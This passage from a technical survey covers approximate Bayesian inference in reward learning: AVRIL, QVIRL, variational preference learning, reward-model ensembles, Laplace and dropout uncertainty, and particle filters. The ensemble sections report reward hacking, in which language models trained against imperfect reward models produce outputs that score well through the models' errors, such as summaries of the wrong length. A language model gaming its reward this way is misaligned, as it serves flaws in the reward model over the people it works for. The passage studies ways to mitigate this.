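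A short calculation shows what it does to the uncertainty. Suppose the implied reward at some state equals the mean of the encoder's Gaussian. If the prior variance is s², the terms that involve the encoder's variance v are

½ × (1 − λ) × log v − v/(2s²)

and the best v is (1 − λ) × s². The demonstrations don't appear in this result, so at such a state the width of the posterior depends on λ and not on the evidence. When λ is near zero, the encoder returns the prior. When λ is 1 or more, training can always gain by shrinking v further, and the distribution collapses to a point. If several actions share one reward, the constraint may count several times for each prior term, and the collapse then starts at a smaller λ.

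The means are also biased toward zero. With a standard normal prior, a λ of 0.5 and an implied reward of 1, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of only 0.40. Chan and van der Schaar describe this effect as a useful safeguard against overfitting, and it may be one for imitation. On hospital records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics at least as accurately as the competing methods. But that comparison tests the policy, which can be good even if the posterior over rewards is inaccurate.

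### QVIRL and its distribution over action values

Bajgar and colleagues developed Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which keeps the uncertainty that AVRIL discards. For each state-action pair, its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers describing the pair. Pairs with similar descriptions get strongly correlated Q-values. These outputs define a joint Gaussian over all the Q-values, and QVIRL derives the distribution of rewards from it using the same conversion as ValueWalk.

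QVIRL still approximates the posterior as Gaussian. The true posterior need not be, and in a small test the exact distributions of many rewards were visibly skewed. Converting Q-values to rewards also requires the value of the best next action, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL approximates this maximum by combining the variables two at a time, each time replacing the larger of the two with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. A simpler version uses the action with the highest mean. This underestimates the next state's value, and so overestimates the current reward, whenever the best action is uncertain. For two independent standard normal Q-values, the larger averages 0.56, but the simpler version gives 0.

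QVIRL also changes the likelihood in two ways. It calculates the average probability of a demonstrated action under uncertain Q-values with a formula that matched simulation fairly well, but less closely as the correlation fell. It then takes the logarithm of this average, whereas the true lower bound averages the logarithms. Bajgar and colleagues say only that their objective is similar to the lower bound. The difference favours wider posteriors. Suppose two equally plausible reward functions assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a single observed action. The exact posterior probability of the first is 90 percent, but maximising an objective like QVIRL's gives about 76 percent. This may offset some of the narrowness usual in variational inference.

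### The August 2026 test

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared both methods with a reference posterior represented by 5,000 samples from ValueWalk, the MCMC method described earlier. They generated 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, in which each state had a random reward and every move had a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a random one. A simulated expert with a β of 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps in each gridworld, covering at most 25 of the 64 states.

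| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from the reference posterior over rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Return when planning for the average reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return when planning for bad cases | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

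The distance is how far, on average, probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

If AVRIL's means had been exact, its coverage of 52.1 percent would imply standard deviations about 43 percent of the correct size. But its means were also too close to the prior, so some intervals missed the true values because they were centered in the wrong place. Planning with its average inferred reward did worse than acting at random. This result does not apply to AVRIL's usual policy, which comes directly from the Q-network.

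QVIRL's coverage is good evidence that its intervals are about the right width. However, the true rewards came from the prior, so an algorithm that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have about 90 percent coverage. QVIRL's high returns show that it did learn from the demonstrations. Its action probabilities were still fairly far from the reference, with an average distance of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for AVRIL.

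QVIRL was weaker on rare outcomes. When planning for bad cases, each method maximised the average return over the worst 10 percent of reward functions in its own posterior. Bajgar and colleagues then scored the policies on the worst 10 percent of reward functions in ValueWalk's posterior. Planning for bad cases raised ValueWalk's score from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered its expected return by 4 points. It raised QVIRL's score from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered its expected return by 17 points. The tails of QVIRL's posterior were evidently not accurate enough to show which risks to avoid.

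AVRIL's results depended heavily on the constraint weight, λ. In a separate 3×3 gridworld, the standard deviations should have been between 40 and 64. With λ at 0.1, the posterior was essentially the same as the prior. At 0.2, the standard deviations fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, and at 0.5 they fell below 0.001 in eight. The calculation above predicts this pattern if the constraint counts about five times for each prior term, which matches the five actions per state in these gridworlds.

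The researchers who ran the test had developed both QVIRL and ValueWalk. They took some care to be fair to AVRIL. They chose its λ on ten extra gridworlds to bring it as close as possible to the reference, and they modified it to use the known rules of the gridworld, because the original learns only about states in the demonstrations. The test therefore evaluates their version of AVRIL rather than the original, though both versions use a single set of Q-values.

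Bajgar and colleagues also let each method choose the starting states for up to 30 more expert demonstrations, based on which were expected to reveal most about the reward. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10 queries. They suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty didn't change enough in response to new demonstrations to identify useful queries.

### QVIRL in larger tasks

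In simulated spacecraft landing and motorway driving, QVIRL reached expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. The other methods all caught up when given enough data. Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on the raw screens of two Atari games, using 20 demonstrations for each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that estimates a single set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. No reference posterior exists for tasks of this size, so we can't tell from these scores whether QVIRL's uncertainty was still accurate.

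In a small gridworld, the lower bound fixes the balance between the demonstrations and the prior. In larger tasks, QVIRL can only compare the posterior with the prior on a sample of states, and the designer has to choose a weight for that comparison. That weight affects the width of the posterior, as λ does in AVRIL, which is a reason to doubt QVIRL's uncertainty estimates in these tasks.

The width of the posterior can change an agent's decision. In one small example, an agent could reach its goal quickly by crossing a tile with an unknown reward, or go around it. Under QVIRL's average reward, crossing was worth 8.0 and going around 5.2. When the agent subtracted two standard deviations to be cautious, crossing was worth only 2.7, so it went around. If the posterior had been half as wide, crossing would have been worth about 5.3, and the cautious agent would have crossed.

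### AVRIL's objective in language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adapts AVRIL to text. In its method, Approximated Variational Alignment, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). One part of the network outputs a mean and standard deviation for the reward at each token, and another outputs Q-values. The objective has the same three terms and λ as AVRIL's.

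To learn from comparisons, the method also makes rejected responses less probable. The lower bound that Cai and colleagues derive contains log(1 − P) for the rejected responses, but they train with −log P instead, so their objective is no longer that bound. They report better results than Bradley–Terry reward models and direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Like AVRIL's results on hospital records, these are evidence that the average rewards are useful. But the method still uses the approximation that made AVRIL's standard deviations unreliable, because its network also has only one set of Q-values.

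### One network for everyone's feedback

Ordinary variational inference solves a new optimisation problem for each data set. Amortised inference trains one network to map feedback to an approximate posterior, so a new person's feedback needs only a single pass through the network. The network may not output the best member of the family for that person, which adds amortisation error to the error from the choice of family.

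In an extreme case, this error makes the network overconfident about the users who gave the least feedback. Suppose half the users give one piece of feedback and half give nine, the prior variance is 1, and the exact posterior variance after k pieces is 1/(1 + k). Suppose also that the network gets everyone's mean right but outputs the same variance for all of them. The variance with the lowest average divergence is 1/6, which gives every user a standard deviation of 0.41. The correct value is 0.32 for users who gave nine pieces of feedback and 0.71 for those who gave one. For the users who gave one, the network's 90 percent intervals contain the true value only 66 percent of the time.

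A real network can do better if its input shows how much evidence there is, but some designs leave that information out. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model meant to be less certain about behaviour that people have rarely compared. The network takes a trajectory and outputs a distribution over the probability that the trajectory would beat an average one. The number of comparisons isn't an input, so a rarely compared trajectory that resembles common ones may get a narrow distribution that is appropriate only for the common ones.

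Variational Reward Modeling (*VRM*; Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides a judgement into two hidden parts. One network takes the prompt and outputs a distribution over the weights of goals such as safety or helpfulness. Another takes the prompt and response and outputs independent Gaussians for features such as coherence. Neither network receives the annotator's preference between responses as input. The exact posterior for a particular judgement would depend on that preference, so the outputs can reflect it only through what the networks learned in training. The method also adds a term, separate from the lower bound, that pulls the weights toward separate scores for each goal.

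Amortisation can also be used in the human model. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), a network learns to predict the best action for a person with given costs and beliefs, so inference doesn't have to solve that person's decision problem each time. Any error in the network's predictions then changes the likelihood, much as an inexact planner does in MCMC.

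### When the posterior for each user is the prior

Amortised inference is especially useful for learning what individual users want, since few of them will give much feedback. A single Bradley–Terry reward model averages over people who disagree. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each user a hidden variable z. An encoder takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian over z, and a decoder scores responses given z. Both are trained on the lower bound, with a standard normal prior on z. The learned scores can differ greatly in scale between users, so the paper adds a step to rescale them.

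The lower bound also has a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs the prior for every user, the KL penalty is zero, and the decoder can still fit the majority's preferences by ignoring z. This failure, called posterior collapse, differs from the collapse in AVRIL, where the variance goes to zero. Here the distribution over z stays as wide as the prior, but the predicted rewards don't depend on z, so the system treats every user as the same average person and its predictions show no uncertainty about who the user is.

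In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) observed this in practice. They simulated users who each judged responses by one standard, such as honesty or helpfulness, and measured the share of z's dimensions that varied between users. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred response.

| Standards and model size | One reward for all | Variational preference learning | Share of z in use | Kim and Kim's method |
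|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% |
| Two, 8 billion parameters | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% |
| Four, 3 billion parameters | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% |
| Four, 8 billion parameters | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% |

With four standards, the method collapsed completely and was no more accurate than a single reward model. With two, most of z was in use but accuracy hardly improved, so an active encoder does not guarantee that the system has learned anything useful about its users.

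The KL penalty probably didn't cause the collapse. Kim and Kim gave it a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in these runs, so the penalty for telling four kinds of user apart would be almost zero. With two standards, the method collapsed at a weight ten times smaller, the opposite of what one would expect if the penalty were the cause. Their explanation is that the encoder's early output is too noisy to be useful, so the decoder learns to rely on the text alone, and the encoder then has little to learn from.

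If the likelihood term is an average over ten comparisons per user, a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is also equivalent to counting each comparison about 33,000 times. Even without a collapse, the spread of z would then be far too narrow to measure uncertainty about the user.

Kim and Kim detect collapse by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder gives both users the same distribution, while a working one flips the sign of the mean and keeps the variance the same. Their method trains the encoder to behave like the working one and changes how z enters the decoder. It prevented collapse in every setting they tried. The method makes the encoder respond to what people choose, but it doesn't ensure that the variance is correct.

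*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports posterior collapse in variational preference learning, but there the encoder produced undefined values in two robotics tasks and training broke down. An encoder that returns the prior for everyone is harder to notice than this obvious failure, because it keeps running and its accuracy looks like that of an ordinary reward model.

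## Point estimates, ensembles and other shortcuts in large reward models

Variational methods return a distribution over reward functions, though its width may be wrong, whereas the usual reward model for a language model gives only one reward function. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a "head" that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the average negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the recorded choices. The weights that minimise this loss are the maximum-likelihood estimate. This estimate is a very crude approximation to the posterior, because it ignores the prior and puts all the probability on one set of weights.

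### What a single fit loses

Suppose response A beats response B in all three of their comparisons, and the difference d between their scores can take any value. The likelihood keeps rising as d grows, so the best-fitting difference is infinite and the predicted probability that A wins again is 1. But with a uniform prior on the probability of choosing A, the exact posterior for d has a mean of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, and a standard deviation of 1.39. Under this posterior, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the principal prefers B, and A has an 80 percent chance of winning the next comparison.

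Unanimous results are the normal case in language-model data, because annotators usually compare each pair of responses only once. Scores stay finite partly because the network uses the same weights for every pair, and partly because training stops. If d were free and training moved it in small steps from zero, it would follow

d + exp(d) = t + 1

where t is the step size times the number of steps. The difference is 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. Training for ten times as long therefore adds about 2.3 points to the preference without any new evidence.

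A penalty on extreme scores also keeps them finite, but then the penalty largely determines the score of a clear winner. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, studied this in education, where examiners grade essays by comparing them in pairs. The most common penalty in that field in effect subtracts 0.3 wins from an essay that won every comparison. An essay that beats all 20 of the average essays it is compared with scores 4.2 with that penalty and 5.3 with a penalty of 0.1. In simulations with 100 essays and 20 comparisons for each, all four penalties they tried greatly reduced the bias when the pairings were random. When each round paired essays with similar records, only one of the four, a less common penalty, worked.

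### Good squared error, poor bias

Another way to keep scores finite is to limit their range. In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) analysed maximum likelihood with every score restricted to between −B and B, assuming that the true scores also lie in that range. With k comparisons of every pair, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and earlier work had shown that no estimator can improve on that rate. With N items, however, the largest bias shrinks no faster than 1/√(Nk). A small change to the method reduces it to roughly 1/(Nk), ignoring logarithmic factors.

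The bias comes from clipping estimates at the limit B. If an item's true score is exactly B, its estimate falls below B in data sets where it does worse than expected, but can't rise above B in those where it does better. The errors therefore don't cancel, and the average estimate is too low. Items at the bottom get scores that are too high for the same reason. In a simulation with 25 items and five comparisons per pair, maximum likelihood consistently underrated the best items and overrated the worst.

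Wang and colleagues' correction "stretches" the limit from B to some larger A and changes nothing else. For two items with true scores of 1 and −1, the table gives the average estimate of the first item's score.

| Comparisons | Limit at 1 | Limit stretched to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

The stretched estimate is too high because a lucky run of wins raises the log odds by more than an equally unlucky run lowers them. This second bias shrinks faster than the clipping bias but is larger with five comparisons. The theorem applies only to large numbers of items and comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with ten items, the best limit was always above the true one and moved closer to it as comparisons accumulated.

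This is bias relative to the true score, whereas approximation error is measured against the exact posterior. If an item wins all 20 comparisons, maximum likelihood with the limit at 1 gives it a score of 1. The exact posterior mean, with a uniform prior over the same range, is 0.86. So an estimator can underrate the best items on average and still overrate a particular winner compared with the exact posterior. Large reward models rarely have an explicit limit, but penalties on large weights and early stopping also hold back extreme scores and may similarly understate strong preferences.

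### Equally good fits that disagree

Suppose a reward model scores responses only on length and accuracy, and in every training pair the preferred response is one unit longer and one unit more accurate. The likelihood depends only on the sum of the two weights. A model with weights of 2 for length and 0 for accuracy gives the preferred responses a probability of 88 percent, and so does a model with the weights reversed. When one response is one unit longer and the other is one unit more accurate, the first model gives the longer one an 88 percent chance of being preferred and the second gives it 12 percent. Averaging over the exact posterior under a symmetric prior would give 50 percent, but maximum likelihood returns whichever fit the training happened to reach.

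Large reward models with similar accuracy can still disagree about which output is best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times with different seeds. On held-out summaries, the largest reward models chose the one humans preferred 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The reward models disagreed even more after the researchers trained a language model to score well on one of them.

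### Ensembles

The most common remedy is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data, varying only the starting weights of the head and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. For five independent Gaussian scores, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so taking the lowest is much like applying a fixed penalty for disagreement.

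The aim was to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model's outputs score well because of mistakes in the reward model. A larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and judged the results in place of people. In best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over single models. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the gain was up to about 75 percent. The two cautious rules showed no reward hacking even at 12,500 samples, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

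Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably worsened the results.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. Ensembles did better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But reward hacking persisted when all the members made the same mistake. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats.

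The members of an ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong if their errors are correlated. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The average of five members then has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/5, while the expected variance between members is 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.96, but the standard deviation between members is only about 0.32. Sharing a pretrained model and a data set tends to raise ρ, and adding more members doesn't lower it.

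Differences between ensemble members' scores can also be meaningless. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so two members can agree about every comparison and still give very different scores. If the ensemble uses the lowest score, that score may always come from the member with the lowest constant, and the ensemble then acts like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

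Even with these problems fixed, ensemble members trained from different random seeds aren't draws from a posterior. Suppose there is one unknown with a prior variance of 1, and n measurements of it, each with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior variance is 1/(1 + n), but fully trained members would all reach the same estimate, so their variance would be zero. Some ensembles keep their members different by penalizing each one for moving away from its own random starting point. If the starting points are draws from the prior, the variance between members is 1/(1 + n)². This is correct when there are no data, but after nine measurements the standard deviation between members is only 32 percent of the exact value. Adding fresh noise to each member's measurements would restore the missing variance.

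Neural networks can fit the same data well in many ways, so separately trained ensemble members don't usually agree completely. Ensembles that share a network take less compute and can be closer to the simple case. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained one reward model with 2 billion parameters, froze everything except the output layer, and trained ten linear heads. The variance between the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4 on every benchmark. The score difference between preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset.

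The heads probably disagree mostly because they started from different random weights, and half a pass through the data did not remove those differences. If so, the size of the disagreement depends on when training stopped. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and randomness in training, but the heads all learned from the same batches, and the loss for a linear head on frozen features has no separate local minima.

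Evidence is mixed on whether shared-network ensembles are good enough in practice. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three linear heads on one model reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. Earlier work had found only limited gains from ensembles of last layers.

### Dropout

Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units during training, which helps prevent overfitting. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that if dropout stays on after training, repeated runs on the same input can serve as draws from a variational approximation to the posterior.

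The width of this approximation depends heavily on the dropout rate. Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and the network rescales the remaining contributions to keep the average at 10. A dropout rate of 10 percent gives the score a standard deviation of 0.33, and a rate of 1 percent gives 0.10. With the same weights, these figures would be the same after a thousand comparisons or a million, whereas an exact posterior would narrow. Tuning the rate on held-out data ties the width to evidence, but a single rate can't ensure that uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar text than for familiar text by the right amount.

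### Laplace on part of the network

The Laplace approximation uses the data to set the width of its distribution over the network's weights. For a billion weights, the curvature matrix it needs would have a billion billion entries, so developers apply the approximation to a small part of the network and treat the remaining weights as known.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) computed a posterior over only the head of the reward model, which has about 512 weights. Training also adjusted about 6 million weights in the last two layers, so the posterior left out the uncertainty in more than 99.9 percent of the weights that the comparisons had changed. They used the posterior to choose which responses to compare, and another reward model labelled the comparisons. After 1,400 comparisons, the learned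 reward model predicted 59.7 percent of new preferences correctly, against 56.1 percent when responses were chosen at random, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 percent, but these came from a single run.

These results are weak evidence that the posterior was accurate. The random baseline did slightly worse with more data, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. The best setting in the larger test also gave no weight to uncertainty when choosing the second response of each pair, although it still used a draw from the posterior to choose the first.

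*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) covered more of the network by using low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 weights instead of a million.

1. Train the adapters on comparisons in the usual way.
2. Apply the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights.
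3. Treat the network as linear in those weights near the trained values, which gives each response's score a mean and a variance.
4. Subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the score.

The mean in step 3 is the ordinary reward model's score, so the method adds uncertainty without correcting the mean. With a single comparison and a wide prior, the Laplace approximation's largest error was in the mean. The posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights, and differences in those weights caused the most disagreement among Eisenstein and colleagues' models.

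Yang and colleagues tested a reward model with 70 million parameters against a 7-billion-parameter gold model, using 1,000 prompts and up to 12,500 responses to each. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Penalising uncertainty reduced this decline. An ensemble also did much better than the single model, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member did better still.

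The formula for the combined method assumes that the members' errors are independent, and its variance omits the disagreement between them. If five members each have a variance of 1 and their means have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives a combined variance of 0.2. Treating the members as five equally probable accounts of the principal's preferences would give 1.5. The designer can rescale the penalty to correct a variance that is too small everywhere, but rescaling cannot correct for missing disagreement that is large for some responses and small for others.

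Penalising uncertain responses doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes the uncertainty from Bayesian reward models as a "theoretically-grounded penalty", but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one natural Bayesian calculation favours uncertain responses. The calculation treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, where r is the reward and β is the weight on staying close to the original language model, and averages this probability over the posterior. If β is 1 and the reward is equally likely to be 0 or −2, the result is the same as for a known reward of −0.57, which is higher than the mean of −1. If the posterior is too narrow, a penalty would therefore overrate uncertain responses, while this average would underrate them.

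Some newer methods build uncertainty into training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the network's internal representation of a response and the last layer's weights as random variables. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples supplied with the prompt.

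### The RewardUQ comparison

Most studies test a single way of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four under the same conditions:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Small-head ensemble | 20 two-layer heads on a frozen language model |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of low-rank adapters |
| Dropout | 20 random masks before the output layer |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for one linear layer |

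The base models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers tried the adapter ensemble and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion because of the compute these methods need. Some base models were general language models, and others had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers used three training sets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested the trained models on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. They ranked the methods with a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

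The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings but did worse than the small-head ensemble on one training set. The choice of base model mattered more than the method, and starting from an existing reward model especially helped the two methods that keep the language model frozen. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was usually no more than ten percentage points. Smaller models were slightly overconfident when they made confident predictions.

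The leading method takes a further shortcut that narrows its posterior. In the Laplace approximation, each comparison contributes to the curvature in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. This factor is at most 1/4, and is 0.105 when p is 88 percent. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in replacing it with 1, which at least halves the standard deviation where the data determine the weights well. The intervals extend only half of that reduced standard deviation on either side, or at most a quarter of the Laplace value. If the Laplace posterior were right, such intervals would contain the true score at most 20 percent of the time.

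The published formulas also average the loss over comparisons when finding the peak but sum it when finding the width. With 62,000 comparisons, this amounts to using a prior 62,000 times weaker for the width than for the peak. The weaker prior widens the posterior where the data provide little information, so the errors have opposite signs for familiar and unfamiliar text.

### No exact posterior to compare with

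*RewardUQ*'s measures can't reliably detect these errors because they don't compare the intervals with an exact posterior. The interval measure counts only cases where the observed frequency in a group of predictions falls outside the average bounds, so an interval from 0 to 100 percent for every comparison would score perfectly. The ranking score penalizes such wide intervals, but it rewards useful confidence, and the correct width may not score best.

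Predictions can also be calibrated across a group and still be wrong in individual cases. Suppose a model gives its favored response a 70 percent chance of being preferred in each of a large group of comparisons, and people prefer that response in 70 percent of them. The model is calibrated on that group even if the exact probability is 90 percent for half of the comparisons and 50 percent for the other half. A system that used these predictions to decide when to ask a person would treat the two halves alike.

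Nobody can compute the exact posterior over all the weights of a large reward model, so researchers cannot measure how far an approximation is from it. They can instead measure calibration, accuracy on new comparisons, or the quality of the outputs after optimisation.

One interpretation is that this gap hides systematic bias. On problems small enough to check, the Laplace approximation understates strong preferences and AVRIL's posterior can collapse, and a larger network would not obviously remove these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons can disagree widely elsewhere. The models also share failures, such as favouring summaries that are too long, and such consistent errors would misrepresent many principals in the same way. But approximation may not be the cause of these failures, since even an exact posterior could reward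 length if annotators tend to favour long summaries.

The opposing view is that only predictions matter. Many different weights produce the same reward function, and designers choose Gaussian priors over weights mostly for convenience, so there is no particular reason to treat the exact posterior under such a prior as the right answer. A crude measure of spread would then be better than an accurate posterior if only the crude measure prevented bad outputs.

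Banerjee and colleagues offer some support for this view. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with a penalty for changing the probabilities of responses. The penalty was proportional to the disagreement between their ten heads. Of these copies, 5 percent ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29 percent of 80 copies trained with an ordinary penalty. The two groups did not differ significantly in average quality. However, variances of around 4 would also make the penalty about four times as strong overall. There was no comparison with an equally strong uniform penalty, so the benefit may come from changing the model less rather than from knowing which scores are uncertain.

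Judging an approximation by its predictions is most justified when the tests resemble the system's later use. It is less justified for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which favour responses that are unusual in the training data. With these methods, the posterior's width on unfamiliar text matters most, and held-out comparisons provide the least information about it.

Sampling the weights of a linear head with MCMC could close part of the gap. With the rest of the network frozen, the posterior over the head's few hundred or few thousand weights has a single peak, and a long run could sample it closely. Brown and colleagues already did this kind of sampling with 64 weights for Atari games. Comparing Laplace, dropout or an ensemble with such a sample would measure the error from using that method for the head, but not the error from treating the frozen weights as known.

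## Repeated updating and the choice of questions

An assistant that questions its principal has to update its belief after every answer, and it usually uses that belief to choose the next question. If the computation is exact, updating one answer at a time gives the same posterior as processing all the answers together, because each posterior serves as the prior for the next answer. If the assistant uses an approximate posterior as the next prior, any information lost in the approximation is missing from every later belief.

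Suppose an assistant is learning a principal's ideal room temperature. Its prior is a Gaussian with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1, the true ideal is 23, and the principal always answers correctly. Each question asks whether the ideal is above the median of the current belief. Each answer rules out half of the remaining prior probability, so after ten questions the exact posterior lies between 22.9 and 23.1.

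Now suppose the assistant replaces the posterior with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance after each answer. Each "yes" raises the mean by 0.80 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to 60 percent of its previous value. The steps shrink so quickly that the estimate never gets past 22.0, however many questions the assistant asks. About 4 percent of principals drawn from the prior have an ideal that the estimate cannot reach, so their estimates stay too close to the average person's ideal. If the human model allows for mistakes, the estimate keeps moving, but its steps still shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of answers.

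A system can avoid this build-up by storing all the answers and repeating the inference from the original prior each time. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with variational inference, which takes less than a second per round. However, each run still has its own approximation error, and repeating the inference takes a lot of computation for large models.

### Particle filters

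A particle filter represents the posterior by a list of candidate reward functions, called particles.

1. Draw L candidates from the prior.
2. After an answer, weight each candidate by the probability it gave to that answer.
3. Draw L candidates from the weighted list with replacement, so that some appear several times and others disappear.
4. Return to step 2 for the next answer.

In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) use this method to estimate what share of a population would choose each product on a list. Their algorithm never adds candidates after step 1.

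Step 3 loses candidates even when an answer contains no information. If all the weights are equal, drawing with replacement misses about 37 percent of a long list by chance. The table shows the expected result after 60 uninformative answers, which would leave the exact posterior unchanged.

| Candidates at the start | Different candidates left | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 or 4 | 45% |
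| 1,000 | about 32 | 6% |
| 10,000 | about 320 | 0.6% |

With 1,000 candidates, the variance is still nearly right, but few of the 32 survivors are likely to be in the tails.

Informative answers remove unlikely candidates sooner. In the train example, Thrift still has an exact probability of 2.6 percent after the principal's two choices, but a filter with 50 particles has about a one in three chance of having lost every copy of it, after which no later answer can restore it.

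The initial list of candidates may also contain nothing close to the truth. If the answers would narrow each of five reward weights to a tenth of its prior range, only about one candidate in 100,000 is close enough, and a list of 1,000 has about a one percent chance of including one. The filter then concentrates on the candidates that fit the answers least badly, and their narrow spread can be mistaken for certainty about the weights.

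Skipping step 3 doesn't solve the problem, because the variance of the weights is then guaranteed to grow until a few candidates dominate, as *SPO* (2024) notes. A common compromise is to resample only when the effective sample size, one over the sum of the squared weights, falls below a threshold. For the exact train posterior, with weights of 62.3, 35.1 and 2.6 percent, the effective sample size is 1.95. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), which infers a causal diagram from an expert's judgements, combines this rule with a Metropolis–Hastings step that makes a small random change to each resampled candidate. This step creates new candidates, but targeting the exact posterior requires the probability of all the earlier answers, so the system has to store those answers. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) instead resets its filter when new evidence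 conflicts strongly with the current belief.

### The extended Kalman filter

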